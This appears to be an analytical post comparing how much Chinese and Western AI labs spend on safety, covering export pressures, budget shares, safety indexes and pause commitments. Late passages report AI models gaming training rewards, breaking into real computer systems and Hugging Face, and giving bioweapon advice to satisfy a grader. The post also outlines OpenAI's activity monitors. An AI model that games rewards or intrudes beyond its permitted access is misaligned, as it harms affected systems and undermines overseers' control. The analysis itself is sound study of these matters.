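Reuters reported on July 7 that Beijing had met with AI companies about export limits on advanced models, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities.

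Moonshot announced its curbs a week later. The draft probably came too late to cause them, because a company has to remove data before training on it, but the July meetings came early enough. If publishing weights counts as an export, a model that is weaker at hacking may let Moonshot keep publishing.

Xi Jinping also spoke of AI "loss of control" at the Shanghai conference that month, his first known public mention of the risk for AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. DigiChina's contributors doubted that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by the phrase. The labs' steps concerned hacking, so the speech is less likely than the meetings to have prompted them. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out in September, after GLM-5.3, so it can't have caused Zhipu's delay unless Zhipu knew its contents in advance.

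The startups also faced pressure from Washington. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the Trump administration was all but certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. A White House official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot was also preparing to list in Hong Kong, and a visible precaution might reassure investors who feared sanctions.

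Security incidents may also have made the labs more cautious. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and in the week Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, the security firm Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

The effect of foreign customers is less clear, because some of them want fewer safeguards. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in after American models refused to help. A company that sells its model to defenders, as Zhipu does, risks losing them if the model refuses too much. Foreign governments and foreign customers could therefore have pushed Zhipu in opposite directions on safeguards.

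The timing doesn't show which of these causes led Zhipu to delay releasing its model's weights. The delay came seven months after its listing, a few weeks after its second share sale, five weeks after the report of the meetings in Beijing, and just as its model became much better at hacking. Any of the four could have been enough. The tech groups faced the same regulators and didn't need new money, but they are a poor comparison because they keep some of their best models closed and so had less need to delay weights.

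### The figures that would settle it

To show whether safety work grew, each lab would need to publish how many people worked on frontier safety, and how much compute they used, in each half-year since 2024. The dates on which it first ran biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests would also help. The only staff number available, Zhipu's "10+", covers a product-safety unit on a single date.

Zhipu and MiniMax could easily publish most of this. Zhipu already reports how much of the money from its listing is unspent, and could add how much it has spent on frontier safety. Moonshot could include the figures in its prospectus.

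If Zhipu's safety staff grew in the first months of 2026, before GLM-5.2 and the reported meetings in Beijing, the most likely cause would be the money from its listing. If the staff stayed near ten until July and then doubled, something else led Zhipu to hire, because it had already had the money for half a year. If safety staff grew at all four startups in the same months, regardless of when each raised money, that would suggest the government was the cause.

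## Whether Western labs spend a larger share on safety

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish far more frontier safety work than any Chinese lab, but they also have far more money. They may do more because their budgets are larger or because they spend a larger share on safety. Knowing that share would help separate the two explanations, but no Western lab appears to publish it. The available proxies (compute pledges, staff numbers, blog posts and papers) show what a company has announced or chosen to publish, but only roughly how it divides its budget.

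### The same share of different budgets

Labs that devote the same share of their research budgets to safety can still spend very different amounts on it. At 2 percent, a lab that spends $315 million a year on research, close to Zhipu's figure for 2024, would spend $6.3 million on safety. A lab that spends $10 billion on research would spend $200 million, about 32 times as much.

The gap in staff would be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If both labs spent all their safety money on junior researchers at these salaries, the richer one could hire about 570 and the poorer one 31 to 63, a gap of nine to eighteen times. The gap would be wider if the labs also needed compute, because chips are no cheaper in China.

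Differences in budget could explain much of the gap in papers. By the rough calculation earlier from Epoch's ratio and the startups' accounts, Anthropic spent at least 14 times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu did. The Future of Life Institute counted 46 Anthropic safety papers from 2023 to May 2026. If Zhipu had published at the same rate per dollar of compute, we would expect about three papers from it, and a company that averages three would publish none about one time in twenty. OpenAI published 28 papers and spent even more on compute. At OpenAI's rate, we would expect no more than two papers from Zhipu, and none would be unsurprising.

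DeepSeek's count of zero makes chance a less likely explanation. If DeepSeek's budget were as large as Zhipu's and both companies published at OpenAI's rate, there would be about a one-in-fifty chance that neither published anything. But DeepSeek doesn't disclose its budget, and one year's compute ratio is a crude guide to more than three years of research.

Budgets explain the missing tests much less well, because a test costs about the same at a lab of any size. The $6.3 million would pay the 20 researchers in the earlier example and leave about $700,000, enough to cover the $400,000 of compute for the capability tests and automated red-teaming priced earlier. So a Chinese lab that spent 2 percent on safety would publish far fewer papers than a rich American one, but it could still test each flagship model for biological and cyber misuse. If it publishes no such tests, either its safety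 share is smaller or it keeps the results private.

### The public figures

The table lists the public numbers that come closest to a safety share, with Zhipu's for comparison.

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 percent, pledged in July 2023 | Compute it had already secured, over four years |
| OpenAI | About 25 people, May 2024 | One team, called Superalignment |
| OpenAI | About 20 percent, August 2026 | Extra compute for monitoring, relative to the activity it monitors |
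| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, 2025 | Health research and "AI resilience" together |
| Anthropic | About 150 engineers, from April 2026 | Temporary moves to security, reliability and privacy |
| Google DeepMind | No figure found | – |
| Zhipu | 20 to 30 people, late 2025 | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams |

OpenAI made the best known of these pledges in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to that. The team's compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra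 chips between revisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. The 20 percent also applied to a fixed stock of compute, while OpenAI's total was growing. If OpenAI had spread the promise evenly and its total compute had tripled every year, the team would have received 5 percent of the July 2023 stock each year. That would have been less than 2 percent of OpenAI's compute after one year and about 0.2 percent after three. On that reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving safety a very small share of its compute.

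*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary, puts the team's actual allocation at 1 to 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware. That is plausible given Kahn's account, but an unsigned summary is weak evidence for a specific figure.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 and reassigned the members after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Fortune (2024) later named eight more researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. But the team was only one part of OpenAI's safety work. After Leike's resignation, the company's chief executive and president said they would put more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. OpenAI may therefore have kept the share it spent on safety steady while changing what it spent the money on.

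OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, which is not the share of its total spending that goes to safety. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are supposed to stop the activity unless they can rule out a breach within 30 minutes.

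The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, monitoring would take up 2 percent of the total. Monitoring takes up the same percentage of compute at a small lab as at a large one, so a shortage of money is a weaker excuse for not doing it than for not having an interpretability team.

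The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, has committed $25 billion, but this is not part of a lab's research budget. The commitment covers curing diseases as well as technical work on AI resilience, and OpenAI did not say how the money would be divided when it told the Future of Life Institute about the commitment.

Anthropic's figure comes from *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on August 31, 2026. The staff moves began in April, when the security team led a company-wide effort to harden Anthropic's defences. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs.

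At a junior researcher's pay of $350,000, three months of 150 engineers' time would cost about $13 million, and the delay to new products presumably cost more. This is hard to classify as frontier safety spending, because protecting model weights from theft prevents misuse but keeping a service running reliably is ordinary engineering. Anthropic also did not say how many engineers it has, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of them the 150 were.

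Western labs disclose even less about permanent safety staff. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Future of Life Institute no numbers in late 2025 or in 2026. Zhipu reported 20 to 30 technical staff, which would be 3 to 5 percent of its mid-2025 research staff. But it declined to say what they did, and the count included its post-training team, which also makes models more useful. Its later answer of "10+" covered a single unit, so the lower number does not show that Zhipu cut its safety staff.

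### Safety as a share of published research

Finke tried to measure the share directly in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. He estimated that the safety share of output had risen over time at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but had fallen a good deal at Anthropic since the company's early years.

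The fall in Anthropic's safety share is less certain than it looks, because Finke did not include the separate alignment blog where the company publishes much of its safety work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. Finke considered his measurement accurate but doubted how closely it related to what he wanted to know.

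A larger problem, raised by a commenter, is that labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, because rivals would copy it, but have less reason to hide safety research. Their published work therefore probably overstates safety's share of their spending. At Chinese labs, published work could instead understate that share. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its model designs in detail and may keep its cyber tests private.

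### How far the labs are from a third

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers have proposed spending a third of research budgets on safety. For Zhipu in 2025, that would have been about 1,060 million yuan ($149 million), 26 times the pay of the 20 researchers. For a lab with a $10 billion research budget, it would be $3.3 billion, more than five times the highest estimate given earlier for a year of Western philanthropy on AI safety.

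None of the publicly available numbers suggests that any large lab is close to the share Bengio and Hinton asked for. A rough total for a lab like OpenAI might be 6 to 7 percent of compute, made up of 1 to 2 percent for alignment research, nearly 3 percent for safety training and 2 percent for monitoring. The first number comes from the anonymous summary, and the other two depend on assumptions about how much training concerns safety and how much activity OpenAI monitors. The real total could easily be half or double this estimate, but even double would be well under half of what Bengio and Hinton asked for.

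The $10 million team in the earlier budget model would have cost Zhipu 2.2 percent of its 2025 research budget, about a fifteenth of what that proposal calls for. If leading Western labs spend roughly 6 percent on safety, Zhipu could have a useful safety team with little more than a third of their share.

### Rich Western companies with weak records

Money alone does not determine how much safety work a company does. Meta and xAI are not among the leaders, with the Future of Life Institute counting nine safety papers from Meta and none from xAI. Epoch AI counts both companies, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among the best-resourced developers of advanced AI, and Meta has its advertising business to draw on.

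In its July 2026 edition, the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. It noted that xAI had no results on whether its models could speed up AI research, and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision. In the previous edition's survey, xAI said it had no plan for keeping advanced AI under control, while Zhipu, with a small fraction of xAI's resources, said it was working on one.

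Meta's record has improved. Its safety framework now gives more information on how the company identifies risks, and Meta pays outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophic harm. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking between December 2025 and July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted both changes.

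Some of this change may reflect openness rather than safety work. xAI answered the institute's survey for the December edition but not for the July one, and Meta did the reverse. In both editions, every company that answered ranked above every company that didn't. Companies with more to show are probably more willing to answer, but answering also earns points directly and gives reviewers more to read. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer either time, so their scores may be too low. xAI's record still looks poor, because it has published no safety papers, whether or not it answered the survey.

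Mistral is the nearest Western equivalent to the Chinese startups, since it also publishes open weights and is much smaller than the American leaders. If economic pressure explains the Chinese startups' safety spending, Mistral should spend a similar share, and its safety record does look similar or worse. It came last in the Index, below Zhipu and DeepSeek, with no safety papers and no published safety framework. A shortage of money could explain this, but the institute also says that Mistral's leaders play down or dismiss frontier risk, which suggests that they would not spend much on safety even with more money.

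Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models. It said its customers decide how to adapt a model and can build in the controls their use requires. That is a reasonable answer for harmful chatbot replies but a poor one for biological misuse, because an attacker who downloads the weights will not add controls.

### Anthropic when it was small

Anthropic's early years are the strongest evidence that a startup without much revenue can make safety a large part of its work. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him, according to Contrary Research. A founder quoted there says the group believed that models would keep improving with more compute and that larger models would also need alignment. Anthropic still says it began as a safety research lab. In Finke's data, which start in 2021, safety makes up a larger share of Anthropic's published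 work in the early years than later.

Anthropic then had far less income than a tech group and was spending investors' money, as Zhipu and MiniMax do now. A lab whose founders want to spend a large share on safety can pay for a team long before it is rich. Zhipu's founders could have done the same in 2023, when the company spent 529 million yuan (about $75 million) on research. A $10 million safety team would have taken 13 percent of that, which is a lot, but Anthropic's founders built the company around such work.

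The comparison with Anthropic is not entirely fair to Zhipu. Anthropic's founders had already worked together at OpenAI, and they did not have to find safety specialists in a country that has few of them. They could buy the best American chips, and their reputation helped them raise money from investors who liked the emphasis on safety or at least did not mind it. Nobody has shown that Chinese investors would reward that emphasis. A Chinese founder with the same beliefs would have had a harder time, but not mainly because of a lack of revenue from customers.

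Anthropic's later years don't fit well with the idea that labs spend a larger share on safety as they grow richer. If Finke's trend is right, the safety share of Anthropic's published work fell while its revenue rose. The most obvious explanation is that Anthropic had more products to write about, but Finke's data still give no sign that extra money raised its safety share.

### Whether two companies account for the American lead

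Nathan Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that "a lot of the safety differential" between American and Chinese labs would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the podcast's written notes, most of it would.

The Index allows a rough check. The table compares the average for the five American companies graded in the Index with the average for the three Chinese ones, then repeats the comparison without OpenAI and Anthropic.

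| Measure | Five US companies | US without OpenAI and Anthropic | Three Chinese companies | Part of the gap that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, December 2025 | 1.87 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 50% |
| Overall score, July 2026 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 44% |
| Safety papers per company, 2023 to May 2026 | 24.6 | 16.3 | 1.3 | 36% |

"A lot" is therefore about right and "most" is too strong, mainly because Google DeepMind published 40 safety papers and scored 2.01 in July. Leaving it out as well removes 77 percent of the July gap and 86 percent of the gap in papers. The remaining two American companies, Meta and xAI, do little better than the Chinese three.

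Leaving out the best performers on the higher-scoring side always shrinks the gap, so the exercise is also biased towards Labenz's conclusion. Removing the two best Chinese companies too would leave only DeepSeek, at 0.47, and the July gap would still be 0.86 points.

Labenz was mainly talking about how well models resist misuse, not about company practices. He relied on Concordia AI's comparison of 47 models, mentioned earlier, which covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. He also relied on jailbreak research by Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, which found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier, and Chinese models easier still.

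This ordering supports Labenz's point that the two companies are unusual. But Chinese models also ranked below Gemini and Grok, so some gap remains without OpenAI and Anthropic. Labenz says the safeguards on Chinese models and services are weaker than those on the leading American ones. Anthropic, one of the two companies he praises, sponsored the episode, but Concordia and FAR.AI reached their results separately.

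Neither source measures the share of spending that goes to safety. A model may resist attack because its developer spent a large part of a small budget on safeguards, or a small part of a large one. Publishing weights also removes filters that a closed service can keep, so two labs that spent the same on safeguards could get different results. Labenz's evidence better supports the claim that the American companies differ greatly from one another. All five are far richer than Zhipu, and they range from first to seventh of nine on the Index.

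### Competition inside the rich labs

Western labs have also said that competition limits their safety work, although they have much more money than Chinese startups. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources confirmed that the team was short of compute. OpenAI had one of the world's largest supplies of AI chips, so its managers were choosing how to use them, as Alibaba's do.

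Commitments to pause have weakened too. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to set firm conditions under which the company would stop developing or releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute says the third version, from 2026, retreated from these conditions, and has asked Anthropic to restore them. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the result a "trust us" regime. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some of the four companies made their promises depend on what competitors do.

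Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which need work across the whole company. A company can spend heavily on such goals without agreeing to pause development. Anthropic's weaker pause commitments therefore do not show that the share it spends on safety has fallen, only that a leading lab with billions of dollars will not promise to pause if that means falling behind. Low token prices and export controls cannot be the reason, since Anthropic charges high prices and can buy American chips. If rivalry alone has this effect on Anthropic, it probably has the same effect on Zhipu and Moonshot, and would continue to even if their margins improved.

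Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down for safety in 2026. Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February after it noticed the model gaming its rewards. From April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than a tenth of the environments. After it learned in July that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, it paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. Some of this was ordinary quality control, because a model that cheats in training is also a worse product.

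Anthropic also deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed environments to see what effects the flaws would have had. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. A poorer lab would struggle to match this work, because the experiment uses a model close to a flagship for research that will never produce a product.

After its own agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It said the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. In 2024 it had refused its Superalignment team extra chips. OpenAI attributed its new urgency to the break-in and to early signs that its next model might have critical hacking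 ability.

A later disclosure shows that such restrictions may disrupt research less than they appear to. On August 7 OpenAI limited where its staff could run its new model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent in the following week. Researchers found other uses for the capacity, and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The July pause was more disruptive, because OpenAI's reinforcement learning fell sharply while its teams rebuilt their systems.

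A lab that stopped all research for two weeks while still paying all its costs would lose about 4 percent of its annual budget, or $385 million for the lab with $10 billion and $12 million for the one with $315 million. In both cases the pause would cost nearly twice as much as a year of safety work at 2 percent of the budget. But a small lab has fewer other projects that could use its chips, and it may have promised investors a new model by a certain date.

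Zhipu had enough cash for such a pause. At its early 2025 rate of spending, two weeks would have cost about 153 million yuan, or 2 percent of the reserve it held after its listing. Its managers might have worried more about losing two weeks to Moonshot and DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Anthropic have the same worry about each other. OpenAI has said it will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". Anthropic wants a mechanism that would slow the whole industry together and let each company verify that the others comply.
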